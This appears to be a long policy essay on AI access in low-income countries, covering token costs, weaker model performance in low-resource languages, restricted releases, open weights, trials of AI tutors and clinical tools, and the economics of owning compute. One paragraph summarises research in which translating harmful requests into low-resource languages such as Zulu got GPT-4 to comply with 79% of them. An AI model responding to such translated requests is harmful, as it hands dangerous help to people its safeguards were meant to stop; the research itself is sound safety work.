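Developers can reduce this penalty. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a sample sentence under the old and new tokenisers. The Gujarati version fell from 145 tokens to 33 and the English one from 27 to 24, which cut the cost of Gujarati from more than five times that of English to about 1.4 times. The 20 languages in OpenAI's comparison included none from sub-Saharan Africa. A company that wanted to show progress for low-income countries could publish the same figures for Amharic, Hausa and Chichewa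 with each model release.

### How much worse the answers are

Researchers call a language "low-resource" if little digital text or speech exists in it for training AI models. Speakers of these languages pay more for worse answers, which Song and colleagues call a "double tax".

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, gives some idea of how much worse models do in some languages. It reports scores on a long multiple-choice exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored about 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. The faster version scored about 88%, 82% and 66%. Swahili is spoken in several low-income countries, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so its small gap with Spanish is good news. The faster version's lower scores are more worrying,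 since people who can't pay are more likely to end up with the cheaper model.

Both results probably overstate the models' abilities. The exam was written in English and includes subjects such as American law and history, so a model can do well on it in Swahili while knowing little about life where people speak Swahili. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) criticises this kind of test. A health exam translated from English, for example, may hardly touch on tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries. The paper also cites a Microsoft Research review that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test.

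One alternative to translation is Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with community health workers in India. The workers supplied the terms people actually use and said how long people like answers to be. Such tests take more work than translation, but they measure what a clinic would need to know.

Evidence on the newest models is less exact. Song and colleagues report, without giving scores, that systems in 2026 can take questions in languages such as Lingala, spoken in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but tend to be slower and less reliable in them. One cause they describe is that a model asked in a low-resource language tends to draw on documents in that language, even when these are few and poor and better information exists in English. A nurse who asks in Chichewa could therefore get a worse answer than a colleague who asks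 the same question in English.

They also say that most low-resource languages cannot yet be systematically tested for safety. As a result, nobody can say how often a health care chatbot gives dangerous advice in those languages. At the New Delhi summit in February, companies pledged to do more multilingual testing.

### Building models for the missing languages

The best-known regional language models do little for low-income countries, mostly because of where they come from.

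- Latam-GPT, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, builds on a model from Meta and concentrates on Spanish and Portuguese. No country in Latin America is low-income.
- SEA-LION, from AI Singapore, covers eleven languages of Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Early versions were trained from scratch, while later ones build on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. No country in Southeast Asia is low-income either.
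- InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Hausa is the most widely spoken language in Niger.

InkubaLM is also the only one of the three designed from the start to be tiny. With 0.4 billion parameters, it can run on a cheap device. Its makers reported that it matched much larger models on several tests in African languages and beat many of them at judging whether a text was positive or negative. But a model that small can't store much medical or legal knowledge, so it would be better suited to sorting messages than to advising a nurse.

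The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Most African languages have fewer than ten hours of clearly licensed, usable audio, according to the World Bank. That is far too little to build the speech recognition that the phone line for farmers depends on, which must handle different accents and background noise.

The most encouraging case is Malawi, where the National Language Data Trust, a partnership between a World Bank programme and the Malawi Research and Education Network, signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. The amount of good Chichewa audio grew from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. A preliminary estimate puts the cost at less than $10 an hour for audio, text and video together. If other countries could match that price, 10,000 hours would cost under $100,000 per language. Radio archives are the obvious source, but many small languages have little radio. Volunteers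 such as the Masakhane research community have also built data sets for dozens of African languages, but mostly with short-term funding.

### Permission

Our nurse could have power, a phone, cheap data and a model that works well in Chichewa, and still be refused permission to use it. Of the five conditions, permission depends least on Malawi and most on decisions made abroad.

**Country lists.** AI companies publish lists of the countries they serve. OpenAI's early list for ChatGPT left out Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which together have about a third of the people in low-income countries. OpenAI has since extended the list. Companies leave countries out because of American sanctions, local laws, fraud or a market too small to justify the paperwork. They rarely say which reason applies, so a government that wants its country added often doesn't know what it would have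 to change.

Other firms can also block access. People could once use ChatGPT through WhatsApp, which was convenient in countries where many people use the internet mainly for WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, then changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots, and ChatGPT became unavailable there in January 2026.

**Restricted releases.** More recently, companies have begun to hold back models because of what they can do. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, and instead gave it to selected organisations to find and fix software flaws. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of all new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Models already on sale remain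 available.

There are strong reasons for restriction. If a model can break into company networks, criminals can use it to do so. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut people off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, and users can train away its safeguards. Low-income countries would be among the victims. Their banks and ministries often run old software with few specialists to defend it, and the World Bank warns that cyberattacks could spread especially fast in such places.

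People who are left out can accept all of this and still object to how it works. Selected access tends to go to organisations that the company already knows, and few of those are in Ouagadougou or Lilongwe. The skill that makes a model dangerous can also be used to find the holes in a country's tax system before a criminal does, but the places with the weakest defences get the tool last. Governments of low-income countries have no part in deciding who is selected or when a restriction ends.

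Filters may improve in English but remain weak in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to cooperate with 79% of the requests, compared with fewer than 1% in English. The model is old, but Song and colleagues still describe safeguards as weaker in such languages. A company that tests its filters mainly in English could lift a restriction too early. It could also decide that the simplest fix is to block the languages or countries where the filters fail.

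I expect a delay of a few months would do little harm for most uses. A clinic that needs help with drug doses can manage with last year's model, and if Rawat and colleagues are right, the clinic's phones are a bigger concern. Delay matters more for cyber defence and fraud detection, because the attacker may have the newer model. A company could address much of the objection by reserving places in its restricted programmes for the national computer emergency teams of low-income countries, and by publishing the conditions for a wider release. If comparable models were freely downloadable, continuing to restrict access in Burundi would have little to do with safety.

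### Open weights as a way round

A country that an AI company doesn't serve can turn to open-weight models, since nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded copy. The World Bank points out that competition from these models also holds down the price of closed ones.

The best open-weight models now come from China. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. So for now a low-income country loses little quality by choosing open weights, though a model that large has to run on a rented server rather than a clinic's laptop.

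The decline in open releases could end this. Open models made up 56% of notable new models in 2020 and about 40% in 2025, according to figures the World Bank takes from Stanford University's AI Index. The share recovered to 50% in 2023, however, and barely changed between 2024 and 2025. It is also a poor measure of what matters to Malawi, which needs only one good open model. The greater risk is that so few companies make good ones. Meta, once the main American supplier, has kept its recent Muse Spark model closed.

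The Chinese government may also want a say in where Chinese models are deployed. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. Countries could therefore keep using models they have already downloaded, and new ones might still come out with little delay. But the controls would let Beijing restrict new models later. A low-income country that relied on Chinese weights to avoid depending on American companies would then depend on Beijing's decisions.

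The World Bank thinks people overstate the geopolitics, because domestic problems such as electricity, internet connections and data hold back AI more in many developing countries. That is surely right about the two thirds of people in low-income countries who are offline, but it is less reassuring for a ministry that has solved those problems and built a service on one foreign model. Such a ministry can protect itself cheaply by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, writing software that can switch models, and testing the replacement in the local language in advance.

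## Checking that access improves health, schooling and incomes

When the nurse in Malawi gets past every obstacle and asks a chatbot about a drug dose, the company counts one more user, even if the answer is wrong or her patient does not recover. Company programmes still tend to set targets for how many people or clinics they reach. Horizon 1000, which OpenAI and the Gates Foundation launched in 2026, is named after the thousand African clinics it aims to reach.

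### Use and benefit

People can use a tool heavily and gain nothing from it. The World Bank describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps health workers spot high-risk pregnancies. The chatbot could work perfectly and still save no lives if the women have no transport to a clinic that could treat them.

Users' opinions are not a much better guide. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes two clinics in Nigeria where health workers got feedback from a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. The workers said after 95% of consultations that it had helped them give better care, but doctors who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

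Comparing results before and after a tool arrives can also mislead, because most pupils learn something over a term with or without AI. Comparing schools that have the tool with schools that don't can mislead too, since the first to sign up are often the best run. A randomised trial avoids both problems by giving the tool to a random half of the classrooms, for example, while the others carry on as usual. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so the tool is the most likely cause of any large difference that appears later.

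Luck can still produce a small difference, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, they can't rule out that the tool did nothing.

### Tutors in schools

The most impressive result from a low-income country comes from Google's test of its own product in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, covered 48 maths classrooms in 12 government-supported schools, with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly replies with questions and hints, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Pairs of pupils shared a tablet or computer, and their teacher planned and led each lesson. An outside firm set the tests, which pupils took without AI.

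The Gemini classrooms finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60% of it. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or very large.

Google and Fab AI equate the gain from about 15 hours of lessons to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra learning. The figure is large mostly because pupils in poorer countries learn little in an ordinary year. By the same conversion, a normal school year adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations.

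Gains also varied widely between pupils. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average in maths gained an estimated 0.45, while one who started equally far below gained only about 0.06. Weak readers gained about as much as good ones. All of the benefit came in grade 8. Grade 7 pupils who used Gemini did slightly worse than those who didn't, although the study had only 16 classrooms in that grade.

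The result also has a statistical weakness. The Gemini classrooms happened to start behind the others, and comparing final scores without adjusting for this gives a gain of 0.22 with an interval that includes zero. Adjusting for starting scores is normal practice, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so the result should be taken seriously. Repeating the study in another district would still be more useful than any further analysis of this one.

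It would also show whether the tool works with less support. Each school in the trial had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults. About 69% of pupils reached the planned 12 hours, whereas Google and Fab AI note that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. Few ministries in low-income countries could pay for a monitor in every school, or for the roughly 20 devices each class needs at once.

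A tutoring programme in Ghana, a middle-income country, needed much less equipment. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp, with about 500 pupils. All had the same maths lessons, but one group also used Rori on a phone for an hour a week during study hall. That group's maths scores improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than the others'. The result covers only the first year, and one of the researchers works for Rising Academies, the school network that developed Rori. An entry-level smartphone cost about $39 in 2024, so sharing one among 25 pupils would cost less than $2 each, before mobile data, supervision and the AI service.

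The World Bank cites a synthesis of six experiments in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States that found a more modest average gain of 0.12 standard deviations. The Bank warns that even this may be too high because the pilots are small and few. One of the largest gains, 0.31, came from Nigeria. Pupils there used a chatbot in extra after-school lessons that the comparison group did not get, so some of the gain may be due to the extra teaching.

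Unguided access to a chatbot can harm learning. In the Turkish experiment, once the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had practised with an ordinary ChatGPT-style tool did worse than those who had never had AI, because many had used it to skip the work. A version with safeguards for learning largely avoided this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials, reports a similar difference among 95 undergraduates studying construction engineering. Those who used a structured way of questioning the AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, while those who used the AI without guidance gained only 0.09. A free account for every pupil in Niger would be closer to unguided use than to the Sierra Leone trial.

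### Advice by phone

PROMPTS, a free text-message service from the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health, sends advice to pregnant women and new mothers. They can text back questions, which AI sorts so that staff can answer the urgent ones first. Researchers randomly chose which of 40 Kenyan health facilities would offer PROMPTS and followed about 6,000 women. Those offered it knew somewhat more, prepared better for the birth and got more care afterwards, but the improvements were mostly under a tenth of a standard deviation. Gains this small can be worthwhile because texts cost so little. However, the trial relied on what women reported and was far too small to show whether fewer mothers or babies died.

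The clearest evidence on incomes is discouraging. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) compared an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a standard business guide in a trial of 640 small business owners in Kenya. On average, the adviser made no difference to sales and profits. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

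Both kinds of owner asked for advice, but the researchers' exploratory reading of the message logs suggests that the struggling ones asked about harder problems, where general advice was less useful and acting on it could cost money. The pattern resembles that in Sierra Leone, where the strongest pupils gained most. A programme could therefore raise the average while widening the gap between a country's better-off shopkeepers and its poorest, and a company that reported only the average would miss this.

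### Better notes, but not clearly better health

Very little of the research on AI in health measures what happens to patients in poor countries. The World Bank describes a review that found 9,762 studies of health interventions using AI. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and 17 of those measured whether the tool changed patients' health or the quality, quantity or cost of their care.

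Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, show why the choice of measure matters. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult reads the clinicians' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by OpenAI and Penda, evaluated the tool over about 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool.

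A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The notes were again better with AI, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

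Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so AI may have made no difference. Before the adjustment, failure was more common with AI. The result may have reversed because the two groups were spread so unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others'. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, and Agweyu and colleagues say that finding modest changes in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

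Clinicians' response to the tool's advice was a bigger weakness than the advice itself. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases, and the panel found their responses unjustified in 72%. Improving training or supervision might therefore help patients more than improving the model.

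### What one avoided failure costs

In the Kenyan trial, the model cost $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The central estimate is that AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so each failure avoided cost roughly $8. Patients in the AI group also spent about $0.15 less each on antibiotics, or about $150 less per 1,000 patients.

| What the calculation includes | Net cost per 1,000 patients | Cost per failure avoided |
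|---|---|---|
| The AI model only | $40 | $8 |
| The AI model, less savings on antibiotics | $110 saved | None, because money is saved |
| An assumed total cost of $1 per patient, less savings on antibiotics | $850 | $170 |

The last row shows how much the cost depends on what else the clinic needs. Penda already had computers, electronic records and an internet connection. A rural clinic in Malawi that keeps its records on paper would have to buy all of these and train staff to use them. The $1 is only an illustration, but even a modest sum per patient would be many times the cost of the model.

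All three rows also depend on the five avoided failures being a real effect, but the interval runs from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. At the favourable end, the model would cost about $3 per failure avoided, and at the other end a clinic would pay for slightly worse care.

Scaling up could change the result in either direction. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so they may have had less room to improve than those in an overstretched public clinic, where the tool might prevent more failures. Savings on antibiotics would shrink where patients already buy the cheapest ones or can't afford any. The model, a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, is now old, and newer ones may give better advice. Token prices hardly matter here, because even free tokens would cut the cost in the last row only from $170 to $162.

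### Tools that did not fit the clinic

The Nigerian study offers the closest look at why advice that is good on paper may not help. Abaluck and colleagues ran it in two private clinics in Kano with 21 community health workers and 660 patients. A worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading the model's feedback. A doctor then saw the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. Later the doctor rated both plans without being told which was which. The researchers also tested patients for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia to check the plans against laboratory results.

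The doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans. The AI feedback lowered this share by less than one percentage point, a change that could easily be due to chance, but it reduced the share of plans that left out a needed medicine from about 38% to 36%.

The feedback also led to 27.5% more tests that doctors judged unlikely to be useful, an increase from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Workers ordered urine tests for 11.6% of the relevant patients instead of 7.6%, and anaemia tests for 14.5% instead of 9.1%, but they did not find more of the patients who were ill. They ordered somewhat fewer malaria tests, which was an improvement because very few patients had malaria.

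The excessive testing fits the World Bank's point about training data from high-income countries, where ordering one more test is a reasonable habit because a laboratory is usually close by and insurance often pays. In Kano, the patient may have to pay for an unnecessary test, leaving less money for medicine. Abaluck's team had written the model's instructions partly to discourage excessive testing, but this did not fully solve the problem.

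Another cause was missing information, since the model could read only what the health worker had written down. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had noted, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between workers and doctors. The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Having a human check the advice is a common safeguard in such projects, but it added little protection here.

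*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record community health workers' consultations in Rwanda and test whether a model could help decide which patients to refer. According to the World Bank, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. A model that would do well in a written exam can still fail when the room is too noisy for a clear recording.

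In Thai clinics, poor lighting led Google Health's screening tool for diabetic eye disease to reject many of the nurses' photographs. This left patients without a result and far from the nearest specialist, though rejecting poor images is a sensible precaution in a laboratory. The nurses read the patients' written histories instead and sent home those who seemed unlikely to have the disease. The tool was meant to speed up screening but slowed it down, and some patients may have missed a referral they needed.

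AI that reads medical images has improved care in some low-income countries. In Rwanda, patients who got an immediate AI reading of their eye photographs were 30% more likely to follow up a referral than those who waited for a person to grade the images. Software for reading chest X-rays helped patients start treatment for tuberculosis in a trial in Malawi. Low-income countries have fewer than 1,000 radiologists in total, so in many clinics nobody would read the X-ray without software.

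Even so, the cost can be too high for the benefit. In Nigerian lung health camps with portable X-ray machines, adding the software to symptom checks found only eight more tuberculosis cases, while the machines and licences made screening considerably more expensive.

### Building AI for poor countries on purpose

Katya Klinova, who leads AI work for humanitarian and development action at the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, Global Pulse, thinks wider access to existing products will not be enough. In an essay for the Windfall Trust, she calls for wider access and sharing AI's profits, but also for "pro-development AI", meaning applications and capabilities that people in lower-income countries help design for their own problems.

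She considers two possible futures. If AI soon becomes able to do nearly all economically relevant work, poor countries will not need AI with special abilities, but somebody will still have to direct it towards their needs. A system that is very good at discovering drugs might never be used on a disease found mainly in Chad, for the same commercial reasons that drug companies neglect such diseases now. If AI instead remains good at some tasks and poor at others, developers may never build the abilities that poor countries need. Her example is the informal economy, where most people in many poor countries work. Chatbots that speed up office work do little for a market trader or a motorcycle taxi driver.

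Klinova expects pro-development AI to start from a problem rather than a product, and expects most of it to be narrow. It would also need its own tests, such as measuring the output of service workers who use it. She names several obstacles, including that there is no agreed list of the capabilities that would help most and that researchers prefer to extend methods that already work.

The case for simply widening access is that general models keep improving and rich customers pay for the improvements. During the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the schools got the newer model without doing anything. A small model built for one country needs separate funding for every update, and aid projects often end after a few years. Building a tool for poor users doesn't guarantee that it will help them either. The WhatsApp adviser was made for Kenyan businesses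 but didn't help the average owner.

The trials support adapting general models to local use. General models powered both the Sierra Leone lessons and the Penda tool, but people adapted the first with lesson plans and trained teachers and the second with Kenyan treatment guidelines. The Turkish experiment directly compared plain access with an adapted version, and the adapted version did better.

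Narrow tools have the stronger record at reading images. In Kenyan drug shops, software that checks photographs of malaria tests also let a programme direct its subsidies to people who were infected. More customers took the test before buying medicine, and the cost per infected person treated fell. General chatbot companies had little reason to build this software.

For a donor or an AI company with a limited budget, this suggests paying for things that support a general model, such as local guidelines, speech data and teacher training, and for a few narrow tools for diseases or jobs with no commercial market. Klinova is most persuasive about these narrow tools. Her wider claim that poor countries need new AI capabilities on a large scale is harder to judge because nobody has yet built them at that scale.

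A trial in a low-income country could test much of this by comparing people given ordinary chatbot accounts, people given an adapted tool, and people for whom the same money is spent some other way. The third group is needed because the money could go to things that already work. In an earlier randomised trial in Nigeria, adding one doctor to a public clinic significantly improved care and patients' health. If patients and pupils in Malawi or Niger do no better with a company's tool than without it, the money should go to hiring doctors instead, even if the tool's user numbers keep rising.

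## Computing power: own, rent or share

A tool that passes such a trial still needs a chip every time a nurse or pupil uses it. For most people in low-income countries, that chip is abroad and belongs to a foreign company. Many African governments want data centres at home, while several economists think the poorest countries should spend the money on something else. They disagree partly because "compute" can mean either a server in a ministry's basement or a site that uses as much power as a city.

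### Why governments want their own

Compute sovereignty is a country's ability to run the AI it depends on with computing power that others cannot switch off or control. The African Union's Peace and Security Council discussed the wider idea of AI sovereignty in Addis Ababa in April 2026, and the Union's 2024 AI strategy is meant to guide members towards it. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*, which describes both, warns that Africa may end up regulating AI it does not own.

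Governments fear, first of all, being cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it. India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services. War can also cut off services. Africa relies partly on data centres in the Middle East, and some in the Gulf became targets during the conflict involving the United States, Israel and Iran, according to Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*.

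Another reason is control of data, since governments hold medical records, fingerprints and tax files that they would rather not send abroad. Kenya now has its first cloud service built to keep such data in the country, according to Njaaga's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data*. But storing data locally does not guarantee control over it. Under the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, a US court can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Lilongwe.

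Supporters also expect local compute to help local firms and researchers. ITWeb Brainstorm reports that 95% of the members of Zindi, an African network of data scientists, either work on laptops without graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, or borrow GPUs through Google's Colab service. Finally, a ministry that can run an open-weight model on its own machines can more easily refuse a foreign supplier's price rise.

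These arguments support different policies. To protect itself against a cut-off, a country needs to control only enough machines to keep essential services running. Building skills doesn't require ownership, since a student in Lilongwe can learn as much on a rented chip in Frankfurt as on a local one.

### Africa's share and the $60 billion fund

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). Popa puts Africa's share of data centres equipped for AI at less than 1%. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) counts 259 data centres of all kinds on the continent. Rwanda has three, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda have four each. East Africa's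 data centres together draw only about 30 megawatts.

New construction will hardly change Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a report from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, reproduces projections from the International Energy Agency. In these projections, electricity use by African data centres roughly doubles between 2024 and 2030, to about 3 terawatt-hours, while the world total rises from 416 to 946. Even if African capacity tripled while the world's grew in line with those projections, the continent's share would rise only from 0.6% to about 0.8%.

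African leaders' most ambitious answer is the Africa AI Fund. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 52 countries signed a declaration proposing to raise $60 billion from public, private and philanthropic sources, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. Nine months later the fund was still "largely on paper", as News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported. The declaration had no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable, and nobody had settled the powers of the council that would oversee the money. News Ghana mentions no payment by any government, bank or donor, so apparently nothing had been paid in by January 2026.

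Many of the signatories have little money to contribute. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, and some that had promised billions for AI were cutting health and education budgets. Even a fully financed fund would be too small to do much if it also had to fix the electricity supply, since the Institute for Security Studies puts the cost of closing Africa's energy gap at $64 billion a year.

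Newer plans are smaller. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an initiative to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 (eTrade for all, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, 2026). Techsoma reports that the United Arab Emirates has pledged $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. Both amounts cover more than computing power.

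India's AI mission has a budget of about $1.2 billion over several years, less than half of it for computing power. Private providers buy and install the chips, universities and start-ups book time on them, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost of use. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average of around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Because the subsidy is tied to use, the government spends little on chips that nobody wants. But the scheme depends on companies that will buy thousands of chips, and most low-income countries don't have such companies. If Malawi spent the same share of its national income as India, it would have only $3 million to $4 million.

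### The case against building

The World Bank's Indermit Gill thinks developing countries can do without big data centres. David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, warns in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) that governments already have high debts and often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly. He would rather they improved governance and helped businesses use existing AI productively.

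Some governments hope instead that a data centre would pay for itself. A country with cheap hydropower could export computing much as it might export aluminium. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries.

The model starts with the cost of producing an hour of computing in each country. Hardware makes up about 90% of that cost and chip prices are similar everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, mostly because of electricity and cooling. The model then adds the obstacles between seller and buyer. It treats network delay as a loss of part of the computing in transit, and distrust as a surcharge that buyers add to the price of computing from another country.

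Production costs are so close that small surcharges can decide who sells. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but buyers in rich countries distrust them, which eliminates nearly all of their potential exports. Expensive loans also hurt them, since an operator that pays 10 percentage points more for capital spends about $0.29 more per GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour). That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

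Actual investment follows a similar pattern. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing economies, although their costs are middling.

Lokshin's argument is strong against a government building computing capacity for export, especially one with a record of changing contracts or shutting down the internet. It applies much less to a ministry that wants a server for its own hospitals, because that ministry doesn't have to win the trust of foreign buyers. The narrow cost gap even supports small domestic projects, because a chip in Kigali need not cost much more to run than one in Virginia if the owner can borrow cheaply and keep it in heavy use.

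### Training and running are different purchases

A government that asks for "sovereign AI" may want any of several things, and their costs differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

No low-income country can afford to train a frontier model, and regional pooling would not change that soon. A rival could also overtake such a model within months.

**A usable national model.** In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) estimate what Brazil or Mexico would pay for a model that is behind the frontier but good enough for schools, courts and public offices. Their benchmark is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. They assume that chips reach 55% of their top speed. At that rate, about 350 of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish the training in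 90 days, or about 210 in 150 days. The estimated cost is $8 million to $14 million with H100s, and $19 million to $32 million with the older A100, which is cheaper but more than six times slower.

A country that can wait five months for its model needs 40% fewer chips than one that wants it in three.

The total is probably too low. It covers chips and electricity but not staff, data, the building or failed attempts. DeepSeek reported that its final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on chips similar to the H100, while the estimate for Brazil and Mexico implies about 760,000. At DeepSeek's speed, a 90-day run would need nearly 1,300 chips. With servers, they would cost about $55 million, just above the $52 million that Malagon and colleagues set as a realistic ceiling for a public project.

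A country training a single model should rent computing power rather than buy it. Renting the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 would cost $5.6 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. But a low-income country should first ask what its own model would add. Open-weight models better than DeepSeek-V3 are already free to download, and spending the money on fine-tuning one of them would be easier to justify. At the price Malawi paid for Chichewa recordings, $14 million would buy 10,000 hours of speech in each of 140 languages.

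**Running an existing model** is what clinics and schools need, and it takes far less compute than training one. Suppose a ministry offers a mid-sized open-weight model to 100,000 health workers and teachers, each using a million tokens a month. If an H100 processes 2,000 tokens a second and is busy a quarter of the time, since most people ask questions during the working day, each chip serves about 1,300 people and the ministry needs about 76 chips. The true speed could be several times higher or lower, depending on the model, but the ministry would still need only dozens or a few hundred chips.

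Such a cluster would draw about 70 kilowatts, and it would also need batteries or a generator for power cuts. The Institute for Security Studies says that systems such as ChatGPT need tens to hundreds of megawatts each, which Africa cannot reliably supply. That is a good reason for Malawi not to host a service for hundreds of millions of people, but this common argument is weaker against a cluster for its own nurses, which would need about a thousandth as much power.

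### When owning a chip pays

An owner pays for a chip whether it works or stands idle, while someone who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used. Let *F* be the owner's fixed cost per hour, *e* the cost of electricity for an hour of work, *r* the rental price per hour and *u* the share of the time the chip is busy. Owning costs *F* + *u* × *e* for an average hour, and renting costs *u* × *r*. The two are equal when

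*u* = *F* / (*r* − *e*)

Above that level of use, owning is cheaper.

Malagon and colleagues put an H100 at $33,000 and add 30% for the rest of the server, for a total of $42,900. Over a four-year working life, that is $1.22 an hour. Staff, repairs, the building and backup power might add 10% of the purchase price a year, or $0.49 an hour. Lokshin puts ten percentage points of borrowing cost at $0.29 an hour. These add up to an *F* of $2.00 an hour. The chip and its cooling use about 0.9 kilowatts, so at Brazil's industrial tariff of $0.11 per kilowatt-hour, *e* is $0.10 an hour.

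In May 2026, renting an H100 GPU cost an average of $13.55 an hour in Africa and $7.32 worldwide, according to figures in allAfrica from Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks GPU prices. The table shows what an hour of useful work costs at two levels of use.

| Arrangement | Chip busy 20% of the time | Chip busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Own the chip | $10.10 | $2.96 |
| Rent at the African average | $13.55 | $13.55 |
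| Rent at the world average | $7.32 | $7.32 |

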